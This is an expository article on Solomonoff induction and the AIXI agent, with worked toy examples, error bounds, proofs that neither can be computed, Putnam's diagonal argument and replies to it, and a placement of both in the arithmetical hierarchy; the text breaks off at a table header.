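# The uncomputability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and the assumption that the agent stands outside its world

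## Solomonoff's universal predictor and the AIXI agent

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction. Given any record of past observations, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation by weighing every explanation of the record that a computer program could express. AIXI is an ideal agent built on that predictor that chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it initially knows almost nothing about. No computer can run either of them. Ray Solomonoff introduced the predictor in the 1960s, and Marcus Hutter introduced the agent in 2000.

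Researchers study Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI despite their uncomputability because computing power is only part of what makes artificial intelligence hard. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) remark that unlimited computation would make chess, go and backgammon trivial, since a program could search the whole game tree, while predicting the stock market, driving a car or babysitting a nephew would still look difficult. Driving a car is hard because nobody has written down exactly what problem the computer should solve. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) concluded that the problem of AI "has not yet been well defined" and proposed AIXI as a definition. Practical methods can also approximate such an ideal, and theorists can prove theorems about it.

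### Programs as explanations

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a finite table of rules controls a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Turing machines can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input begins with a description of that machine. It is in effect a programmable computer, and its program is the string of 0s and 1s on its input tape. Solomonoff's theory needs a universal machine that reads its input from left to right without going back, calculates on a separate work tape, and prints output bits that it cannot later erase.

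Now fill the input tape by flipping a fair coin. The machine will read some of the random bits and perhaps begin to print. A particular program of three bits turns up at the start of the tape with probability 1/8, and a particular program of twenty bits with a probability just under one in a million. In general a program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Solomonoff's universal prior, $M(x)$, is the probability that the output of the machine begins with the string $x$:

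$$M(x) \;=\; \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine and $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, which finish printing $x$ just as the machine reads their last bit, so that the same program is not counted repeatedly with different useless endings. Short programs get most of the weight, in keeping with Occam's razor. But every program that fits the data keeps some weight, which Hutter connects with Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations that agree with the observations.

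Solomonoff (1964) made modest claims for the idea in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. The paper offers four models of induction, one of which derives prior probabilities from the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. It contains few rigorous results, and Solomonoff was not certain that the first model was equivalent to the other three. His first theorem on the size of the prediction errors came fourteen years later.

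A toy machine with only four programs is enough to show the method at work. (It is far from universal, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Program | Output | Weight at the start | Weight after a first bit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 10 | 0101… | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| 110 | 1111… | 1/8 | 0 |
| 111 | 0, then nothing | 1/8 | 1/7 |

Before any observation, three of the programs print 0 as the first bit, and their weights add up to 7/8. So $M(0) = 7/8$ and $M(1) = 1/8$. Suppose that the first bit is 0. This rules out the program that prints only 1s. Dividing the remaining weights by their total of 7/8 gives the last column, and from it the next prediction: 0 with probability 4/7, 1 with probability 2/7, and no further bit with probability 1/7. If the second bit is 1, only the alternating program remains, and the toy predictor becomes certain of everything that follows. A predictor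 based on a universal machine never becomes certain in this way, because infinitely many longer programs also print 01 and then continue in every computable way, and each of them keeps some weight.

The missing seventh in the toy example shows why $M$ is not an ordinary probability distribution. Some programs print a string $s$ and stop, while others run forever after $s$ but print nothing more. Their weight counts towards $M(s)$ but not towards $M(s0)$ or $M(s1)$, so $M(s0) + M(s1) < M(s)$. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, define it by two conditions: the empty string receives at most 1, and every string receives at least as much as its two continuations together. To get probabilities that sum to 1, one can divide $M(s0)$ and $M(s1)$ by their sum at each step, which turns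 4/7 and 2/7 in the toy example into 2/3 and 1/3.

### What the predictor guarantees

The theory gets its strength from a property called dominance. Let $\rho$ be any computable distribution over strings, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy, and let $K(\rho)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so (its Kolmogorov complexity). Then for every string $x$

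$$\rho(x) \;\le\; 2^{K(\rho)+O(1)}\,M(x)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that depends on neither $\rho$ nor $x$. The reason is easy to see with the coin flips in mind. With probability $2^{-K(\rho)}$ the random input happens to begin with the shortest program for $\rho$, and when it does, the machine can use the remaining coin flips to draw a string from $\rho$. So $M$ always gives at least that fixed fraction of the probability that $\rho$ gives. In fact $M$ dominates a still larger class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose values a program can approximate from below by estimates that only ever rise.

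Even a fraction as small as $2^{-100}$ is useful because it stays fixed as the string grows, while the probability a false theory gives the data, relative to the true one, typically shrinks by some factor every few observations. The true theory therefore soon overcomes an initial disadvantage of $2^{-100}$.

This is easiest to make exact for a sequence without randomness, such as the binary digits of π. Suppose that a program of $k$ bits prints the sequence. That program alone contributes $2^{-k}$, so $M$ assigns every initial segment of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-k}$. The probability of the first $n$ bits is a product of $n$ factors, each of them the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came next. An infinite product can stay above $2^{-k}$ only if nearly all its factors are close to 1. Taking logarithms and using $1-p \le \ln(1/p)$ shows that the error probabilities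 over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most $k \ln 2 + O(1)$, which is the form in which Bauwens and Kuznetsov state the bound. For a program of 1,000 bits, the expected total number of errors is at most about 693 plus the constant.

Random sources need a different yardstick, since even a predictor with full knowledge of the source will make mistakes. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, therefore compared Solomonoff's predictor with an informed one that uses the true distribution $\mu$. Both always guess whichever bit they rate as likelier. If the informed predictor makes $E$ errors on average over some stretch of data, Solomonoff's makes fewer than

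$$E + H + \sqrt{4EH + H^2}, \qquad H < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

and because $H$ does not grow with the data, this amounts to $E + O(\sqrt{E})$. Take a source with a description of 100 bits and ignore the constant, so that $H$ is about 69. When the informed predictor has made 10,000 errors, Solomonoff's has made at most some 17 per cent more; by the time of the millionth error the excess is below 2 per cent. If the informed predictor makes only finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's.

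Hutter illustrates the bound with a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white, and picks a die for each throw by a fixed rule that the player does not know. A bet costs 3 dollars and a correct guess of the colour returns 5, so a player who is wrong less than two times in five makes money. Someone who knew the rule and always named the likelier colour would be wrong one time in three and earn about 33 cents a round. Someone who knew it but named each colour as often as it comes up would be wrong four times in nine and lose about 22 cents a round. If a computer could follow the dealer's rule, a player who uses Solomonoff's predictor and always names the likelier colour will be ahead, in expectation, after about $330 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ rounds, again up to a constant. For a rule that takes ten bits to describe, that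 is some 2,300 rounds.

The term $K(\mu)$ is a problem, though, because it measures the complexity of everything in the data, including parts that nobody wants to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a learner that must tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule for telling them apart is short, but a realistic probability distribution over films is enormously complicated, if it is even clear what one would be, and the classical bound counts both. For classifiers that run within a fixed time limit, they proved that the sum of the label errors, each raised to some power greater than 1, stays below a polynomial in the classifier's length, however complicated the films are. Without that power, the sum can grow past any limit for suitably chosen inputs, though very slowly, even when the correct label is always 0. The problem disappears in a variant of $M$ that takes the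 films as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Theorists of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) already use this variant, and they need it because an agent should not predict its own actions as though they were part of its environment.

### From predicting to acting

Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and developed the theory in full in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). In decision theory, an agent that knows the probabilities in its world chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Hutter proposed using the universal prior in place of the true probabilities when they are unknown.

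The agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent produces an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes, with each machine reading what the other writes. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access, so only actions and percepts pass between them.

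An environment $\nu$ is a rule that takes actions as input and returns probabilities for percepts. The standard notation $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ means the probability of the first $t$ percepts if the agent performs these $t$ actions. $\nu$ assigns no probabilities to the actions. The only restriction on timing is that a percept may not depend on later actions. Otherwise, percepts may depend on the entire history, the environment's rules may change partway through, and no state has to occur twice. Most reinforcement learning methods do not allow such environments.

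AIXI's belief about the world is a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable environments, the universal mixture ξ. In the notation of Leike and Hutter,

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The weights $w_\nu$ are all positive and sum to at most 1, and environments with shorter programs get larger weights. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes learning in AIXI as eliminating machines whose output no longer agrees with the history, just as a first bit of 0 eliminated one of the four toy programs.

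Total reward over an endless future doesn't always show how well an agent does, because it can be infinite for good and mediocre policies alike. One remedy is to discount rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by a factor $\gamma_t$, where the factors have a finite sum. The other is to fix a lifetime of $m$ steps and count each reward in full. In either case, an agent that considers only the next reward can do very badly. In Hutter's chess example, where the reward arrives only with a win at the end of a game, an agent with a horizon of one move plays terribly. Counting captured pieces as small rewards along the way hardly helps.

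With a lifetime of $m$ steps, AIXI chooses its action at step $t$ by the following formula:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl(r_t+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is ξ, written out in terms of programs. It includes every program $q$ that, given the agent's actions, would have produced all the percepts so far and would go on to produce a particular future, and it weights each program by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length. The bracket before it contains the reward that future would bring. Moving left, the formula averages over the possible last percepts, picks the best last action, averages over the percepts before that, picks the best action there, and so on back to the present. AIXI therefore takes the action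 with the highest expected total reward under these weights, assuming that it will also act as well as possible at every later step. Maximum and average have to alternate because a later action can depend on percepts that arrive in the meantime.

A small example shows the effect of this alternation. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 4 bits and one of 5, so their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The agent can pull one of two levers. Under both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right lever always gives 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer. With one step left, the agent should pull left, because the right lever's expected reward is only 1/3. With three steps left, pulling left every time gives 3/2. If the agent pulls right first, it has a 1/3 chance of finding that the lever gives 1, in which case it keeps pulling right and gets 3 in total. Otherwise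 it gets 0 on the first step, switches to the left lever and gets 1 over the remaining two. The expected total is 5/3, so the formula now selects the right lever. The agent explores without a separate rule for curiosity, because what it may learn is worth more over three steps than the 1/2 it gives up.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI's formula directly implies that no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all the environments in the mixture, using AIXI's weights. Hutter's main claim was stronger. He expected, but did not state as a theorem, that no other program could learn to solve problems significantly faster, whatever the environment.

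Part of the case for this carries over from prediction, since the predictions of ξ converge to those of the true environment along the history that the agent actually produces. But good predictions along that history do not ensure good actions, and Hutter pointed out that no active agent can have a guarantee like the error bound above. For example, in one environment, stepping left at the start may lead to full reward forever and stepping right to none, with no way back, while in another the sides are exchanged. No policy does well in both. A predictor that guesses wrongly still sees the right answer and loses one point, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of what it did and may be unable to undo them.

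Even where no mistake is final, learning from rewards can be far slower than learning from observation. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* contains an example in which one symbol repeats forever and the learner never sees it, receiving only a reward whenever it guesses correctly. With about a million possible symbols (20 bits), the learner may need almost a million wrong guesses. For a predictor that sees the symbols, the corresponding bound is about 14 errors plus a constant. Learning from rewards alone thus raises the bound from proportional to $K(\mu)$ to the order of $2^{K(\mu)}$.

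Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Later work showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments this large, so the result does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. AIXI is still optimal on average, but that average depends on the weights given to the environments, which depend on the choice of universal machine.

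Optimality on average is enough for some purposes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, uses AIXI as the upper end of a scale of intelligence. The scale is the Legg–Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Hutter, who both co-wrote the report. It measures the average reward an agent would earn across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. The report places human-level AI somewhere along the scale and superintelligence between that and AIXI. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

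AIXI scores highest by definition, because the score averages the same quantity that AIXI maximises. The comparison is therefore only meaningful if the score is a good measure, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They also note that although AIXI sets the upper limit on this average, it does not earn the highest reward in each separate environment, and a more specialised method, such as a large neural network, may well beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. Since AIXI is a learning method, it should be compared with other learning methods, and a model that has already been trained should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same data. One of the shortcomings they list is that none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world containing AIXI, because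 every hypothesis is a computable environment and AIXI is uncomputable.

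## Why no program can compute either of them

To follow the definition of $M(x)$, a computer would list all programs in order of length, run them, and add up the weights of those that print $x$. It can't run them one after another, because the first program that never stops would hold up all the rest, but it can alternate between them. It runs one step of the first program, then one step each of the first two, then one step each of the first three, and so on, so every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Each time a program $p$ finishes printing $x$, the computer adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that this total never decreases and approaches $M(x)$.

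The difficulty is knowing how much more the total will grow. Suppose another machine has only four programs, and after a billion steps programs 0 and 10 have each printed a 0, program 111 has printed a 1, and program 110 has printed nothing. The total for $M(0)$ is then 3/4. If program 110 eventually prints a 0, the true value is 7/8; otherwise it is 3/4. Running the programs for another billion steps will show which value is right only if program 110 prints something in that time. It might be checking the whole numbers one by one for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, and print a 0 only if it finds one.

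Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. This is the halting problem, and anyone who could compute $M$ could solve it. Suppose someone could calculate just $M(0)$, the probability that the first bit is a 0, to any desired accuracy. To find out whether a program $q$ halts, they would write a program $p$ that runs $q$ and prints a 0 when $q$ finishes. They would then run all programs in parallel until the total weight of those whose output starts with 0 came within $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of $M(0)$. If $p$ has not printed its 0 by then, it never will, because its weight would push the total above $M(0)$, and so $q$ never halts. Since no procedure can decide this for every $q$, no program can calculate even $M(0)$ to any desired accuracy.

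### A sequence that defeats the predictor

The halting problem explains only why this particular sum cannot be computed. A second proof, which Leike and Hutter also give for $M$, shows that no computable predictor can have $M$'s guarantees.

Suppose that a program could compute $M$. It could then also compute the prediction $M(1 \mid x) = M(x1)/M(x)$, the probability that a 1 comes next after $x$. Now use these predictions to build a sequence $z_1 z_2 z_3 \ldots$ one bit at a time, where $z_{<t}$ stands for the bits before the $t$-th:

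$$z_t := \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M(1 \mid z_{<t}) > \tfrac{1}{2},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the predictor favours a 1, the next bit is a 0. If it does not, the next bit is a 1. Either way, the bit that comes next is one to which $M$ gave a probability of at most 1/2. The probability of the first $t$ bits is the product of these $t$ factors, so

$$M(z_{1:t}) \;\le\; 2^{-t}.$$

But a program produces $z$. If that program is $k$ bits long, it contributes $2^{-k}$ to the probability of every initial segment of $z$, and by dominance $M(z_{1:t}) \ge 2^{-k}$ for all $t$. The two inequalities contradict each other when $t > k$, so no program can compute $M$.

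A computer can calculate real numbers only to a chosen accuracy, so it cannot always determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2, but the argument works with estimates. If the computer calculates the probabilities of both bits to within 0.01 and picks the bit with the lower estimate, the true probability of that bit is at most 0.51, and $0.51^t$ also falls below any fixed positive number as $t$ grows. The same argument applies if $M$ is rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1.

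Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's way of building a sequence that differs from the first sequence in a list at the first place, from the second at the second place, and so on. It works against any computable predictor, including very simple ones. Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the probability of a 1 as

$$\frac{\text{ones so far} + 1}{\text{bits so far} + 2}.$$

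| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability of that bit | Probability of the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1/30 |

The sequence that fools Laplace's rule is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. The pattern is simple, but the rule only counts how many 0s and 1s have appeared, and it never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. It gives the first four bits a probability of 1/30 and the first twenty about one in 3.9 million.

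Adding the missing pattern to the predictor only changes which sequence fools it. Suppose a new predictor puts half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on the hypothesis that the sequence alternates, starting with a 1. It gives a first bit of 1 a probability of 3/4, so its fooling sequence starts with a 0. That rules out the alternating hypothesis, and the fooling sequence continues with 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The new predictor gives the first four bits, 0, 1, 1, 0, a probability of 1/60. Adding this sequence as well would produce another computable predictor with its own fooling sequence.

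The sequence $z$ built from the true $M$'s predictions does not contradict $M$'s guarantee for computable sequences. No program can compute those predictions, and although $z$ exists as a mathematical object, no program can print it, so the guarantee does not cover it.

### The proof for AIXI

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is uncomputable too, whichever universal machine supplies the weights, and whether the agent discounts future rewards or has a finite lifetime. This doesn't follow immediately from the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction, because an agent only needs to know which action is better to choose well, and that may be far easier than knowing the exact value of each.

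Suppose some program computes AIXI's policy $\pi$. Then there is a computable environment $\mu$ in which observations don't matter. At each step, $\mu$ runs the program for $\pi$ on the history so far and compares the result with the action the agent took. The reward is 0 as long as the two match, and 1 forever from the first step at which they differ.

AIXI's policy is $\pi$, so in this environment it gets a reward of 0 at every step. The predictions of the universal mixture ξ converge to the truth along the history that AIXI produces, so the value AIXI assigns to its own future, measured as an average reward between 0 and 1, tends to 0.

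The environment $\mu$ is computable, however, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses. It starts with a positive weight $w_\mu$, and its weight never falls below that because it predicts every reward correctly and with certainty. In $\mu$, an agent that departs from $\pi$ now will get the full reward from then on. AIXI therefore values departing from $\pi$ at $w_\mu$ or more, even if every other hypothesis predicts no reward. The value of following $\pi$ eventually falls below $w_\mu$. At that point $\pi$ isn't the best policy under ξ, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is AIXI's policy.

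A tiny weight $w_\mu$, say $2^{-1000}$, only delays the contradiction. The argument requires that the weight stay fixed while the expected reward from carrying on as before shrinks towards zero.

AIXI is by definition optimal under ξ, so the proof's environment can't produce a contradiction when it is built around AIXI itself, which is uncomputable. There is no contradiction because ξ gives that environment no weight. AIXI therefore doesn't consider an environment that rewards it for doing anything other than what it does, even though such an environment is easy to describe in English.

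### Putnam's argument and the replies

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the diagonal argument against universal prediction in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a number measuring how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam reasoned that if there were one correct definition, a machine that predicted according to it would be the cleverest possible learning machine.

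In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument as a conflict between two conditions on a learning method. The method should eventually detect any computable pattern, since human scientists presumably would. It should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. No method meets both conditions, because for any computable method one can construct a computable sequence whose pattern it fails to detect.

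Carnap rejected the first condition. One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects with red ones at the prime-numbered positions. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law if it were true, so an adequate account of those methods had to allow for it. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he only meant to cover laws in which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Putnam's position seems stronger, because a learner who had seen a million objects with red at exactly the prime positions should expect red at the next prime.

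Putnam also believed that a different method could do what Carnap's could not. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method accepts the earliest proposal that still agrees with all the data. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method will settle on it. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that this leaves the hard part, proposing the hypotheses, outside the method. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a stream of proposals that included them all would have to come from an uncomputable source. They asked why Carnap's methods should not have the same help. Sterkenburg agrees, and adds that a Bayesian who is given a list of hypotheses will also converge to the true one if the list contains it. The diagonal argument therefore gives no reason to prefer Putnam's method to a probabilistic one.

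Jaakko Hintikka drew a different conclusion in 1965, that if no optimal strategy can be computable, then uncomputability is no objection to an optimal strategy. This is the natural defence of Solomonoff's predictor. Solomonoff remarked in his 1964 paper that a mixture over all computable distributions is not computable. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write in their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity that his proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

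*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) considers the simplest universal predictor, a weighted sum of all computable distributions. This predictor converges to the truth whenever the data come from a computable source. But by the diagonal argument the sum cannot be computable, so it is not one of the distributions it includes.

In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin put Solomonoff's ideas on a rigorous footing and avoided this problem by enlarging the class. The same approach works for ordinary functions. Suppose a program could list all functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ that a computer can calculate for every input. Then $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also be such a function, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no such program exists. If functions may be undefined for some inputs, because the calculation never ends, a program can list them all. Then $g$ causes no contradiction, because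 $g(n)$ is undefined wherever $f_n(n)$ is. For probabilities, Levin used the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. This class contains $M$, which dominates every member.

This allows a stronger claim for $M$ than reliability on computable sources. Each member of the class is a predictor that can be compared with $M$ on any data, whether or not a computable process produced it. A predictor's loss on each bit is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. If a predictor has weight $w$ in the mixture, $M$'s total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most $-\log_2 w$ on every sequence, however long. For a predictor with weight $2^{-100}$, the difference is at most 100 bits. This bound does not assume that nature is computable, which is an advantage because it is hard to see how anyone could check such an assumption.

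Sterkenburg objects that the rivals are the wrong ones. A predictor has to supply the probability of the next bit, which is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and the ratio is harder to compute than $M$ itself. A program can approach $M(x)$ by estimates that only rise, but no program can do the same for the ratio. Suppose one could. Another program could then build a sequence by adding 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passes 1/2, adding a 0, and repeating these steps forever. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with only 1s would be computable and $M$ would learn it. The whole sequence is therefore computable, yet $M$ gives less than 1/2 to each of its infinitely many 0s, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences.

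$M$'s predictions are therefore only limit computable, which means that a program's guesses at them converge but may rise and fall on the way. If limit-computable methods count as legitimate, then all of them should count as rivals, and the original diagonal argument applies to this larger class too, now using answers to the halting problem. Sterkenburg shows that moving to still more powerful kinds of computation never ends the regress. He concludes that there is no universal learning method and that Putnam was right.

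The dispute is over whether a method has to be computable, not over the mathematics. $M$ still works as a definition of ideal prediction, because its convergence theorem holds whether or not anyone can compute it. But Sterkenburg points out that those who drop the demand for computability lose much of their reason to prefer $M$ to the plain mixture of computable distributions, which is simpler and whose probabilities add up to one. They can reply that a program can at least approximate $M$. But to predict anything, one has to stop the approximation at some point and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and has a fooling sequence like any other. If no program can decide when to stop, the method is still uncomputable. This argument seems right, and it means that no predictor people can build has $M$'s universality. Whether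 such a predictor can come close enough for practical purposes is a separate question, which depends partly on how unusual the sequences that fool it are.

### How complex a good predictor must be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measured how complex these sequences are. He considered predictors that predict a specific next bit and have unlimited time, memory and data. He defined a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

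A program for the fooling sequence needs only the predictor itself and a few instructions to run it and reverse its answer. The fooling sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor, in the sense of the shortest program that prints it. A simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence, as Laplace's rule fails on 1, 0, 1, 0. Letting the predictor choose at random doesn't rescue it, because the program can estimate the chances and pick the less likely bit, which leaves the predictor doing hardly better than a coin. (Reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that may consult them, escape the diagonal argument by answering at random in exactly the cases where it would bite.)

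From this Legg derived a lower limit on the complexity of predictors. A predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to $n$ bits still fails on its own fooling sequence, so that sequence must need a program of more than $n$ bits. Since the fooling sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, the predictor must itself need at least about $n$ bits. $M$ has a one-line definition and learns every computable sequence, but a computable predictor must be long to learn even all the moderately complex ones.

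The limit applies to learning every very complex sequence, but a simple predictor can still learn some of them. For example, a predictor that always answers 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever.

Legg also showed that a predictor of about the minimum length exists. It stores the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that go on printing forever. After $k$ observations, the predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the data. Once $k$ is large enough, the $h$ programs that get this far are exactly those that never stop printing, so the predictor doesn't need to determine whether the others will print more. Writing down $h$ takes little more than $n$ bits, about 1,021 for $n = 1{,}000$. But no general procedure can find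 $h$, because knowing it would make it possible to solve the halting problem for all those programs.

Such predictors can't be found by mathematical proof either, once $n$ is large. A program could search through all the proofs of some consistent formal system until it found one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, and then print that predictor. This program would be short, since apart from a fixed set of instructions it only has to contain $n$, which takes roughly $\log_2 n$ bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of a predictor that needs about $n$ bits. This is impossible for large $n$, so no such proof exists. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine. The predictor that stores the correct $h$ works, but beyond the threshold nobody can prove that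 the stored number is correct. Legg extended both conclusions to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

Legg then showed that the sequences that fool simple predictors are extremely slow to compute. One short, fixed predictor will learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the $n$-th bit within $2^n$ steps. That covers any sequence that a physical computer could print to a useful length. The diagonal argument still gives a sequence that fools this predictor, but that sequence takes longer than $2^n$ steps to compute. So in principle a simple program can learn every pattern that anyone is likely to meet, and the remaining obstacle is time. After $n$ observations, Legg's predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. With only 50 bits of data, that comes to about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps,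 or about 160,000 years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second.

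## How far beyond computation they lie

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Suppose a computer had a device that could answer every question about whether a program halts. It could then calculate $M(x)$ to any accuracy by asking the device whether the running total will ever pass 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. But even this computer couldn't decide, for every program, whether that program prints infinitely many bits. Leike and Hutter placed Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, a standard ranking of uncomputable problems.

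### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks yes-or-no questions by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" in their simplest statement. A program prints something if there is a step at which it prints a bit. Any single step is easy to check, so the statement needs only one "there is", and its level is called $\Sigma_1$. A program stays silent if, for all steps, it prints nothing at that step, which is a $\Pi_1$ statement. A program prints infinitely many bits if, for all numbers $n$, there is a step by which it has printed $n$ bits. This statement is $\Pi_2$ because a "for all" comes before a "there is".

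In general, a set $A$ of numbers belongs to $\Sigma_n$ if

$$k \in A \iff \exists k_1\,\forall k_2\,\exists k_3 \cdots\; \eta(k, k_1, \ldots, k_n)$$

where $\exists$ means "there is", $\forall$ means "for all", and $\eta$ is a relation that a program can check. The definition of $\Pi_n$ is the same except that it starts with $\forall$. A set with descriptions of both kinds belongs to $\Delta_n$.

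| Level | Example | What an ordinary computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1$ | Does the program print a bit within 1,000 steps? | Answer and stop |
| $\Sigma_1$ | Does it ever print a bit? | Eventually confirm a yes, but not a no |
| $\Pi_1$ | Does it stay silent forever? | Eventually confirm a no, but not a yes |
| $\Delta_2$ | Does program A print a bit while program B stays silent forever? | Make guesses that eventually stop changing |
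| $\Sigma_2$ | Does it print only finitely many bits? | In general, not even that |
| $\Pi_2$ | Does it print infinitely many bits? | In general, not even that |

For the $\Delta_2$ example, a computer can start with the guess "no", change it to "yes" if A prints a bit, and change it back to "no" for good if B prints one. Emil Post proved that a computer with a device that answers all $\Sigma_1$ questions could decide exactly the $\Delta_2$ questions, one with a device that answers all $\Sigma_2$ questions could decide exactly the $\Delta_3$ questions, and so on for each higher level.

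The same levels apply to real-valued functions. The level of a function $f$ is the level of the question "Is $f(x)$ greater than a given fraction $q$?" A lower semicomputable function is at level $\Sigma_1$, because its estimates rise toward the true value and will eventually pass $q$ if the true value is above it. A limit-computable function is at level $\Delta_2$.

### Guesses without an error bound

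A yes-or-no question is limit computable if a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. The answer is then yes exactly when there is a time after which all guesses are yes, which is a $\Sigma_2$ condition. It is also yes exactly when for every time there is a later guess of yes, which is a $\Pi_2$ condition. Since the question can be described in both ways, it is in $\Delta_2$. The converse also holds, so for a question outside $\Delta_2$, no program's guesses settle on the right answer in every case. This is why Leike and Hutter call limit computability the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approach.

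Whether a program prints infinitely many bits is a question above that level. A computer could guess "yes" whenever the program prints another bit and "no" during each long pause, but if the program keeps printing and keeps pausing, the guesses never settle. No strategy settles on the right answer for every program, though a different one may do so for this program.

Leike and Hutter compare limit computation to an anytime algorithm, a program that one can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but nobody can tell in general how long that is. To guess whether a given program halts, a computer can run it, answering "no" until it halts and "yes" afterwards, so the guess changes at most once. If a computer could also calculate a time after which the guess would no longer change, it could solve the halting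 problem by running the program until then.

The same reasoning rules out computable error bounds for every function that is limit computable but not computable. If a program could calculate how long to run the approximation to get within any given distance of the true value, running the approximation that long would compute the function.

### Where Solomonoff's prior lies

Leike and Hutter classified $M$ and two variants of it. One is normalised so that its probabilities sum to 1, and the other leaves out every program that stops printing. In each cell of the table, the first level is an upper bound on the problem's difficulty, and the levels after "not" are lower bounds.

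| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
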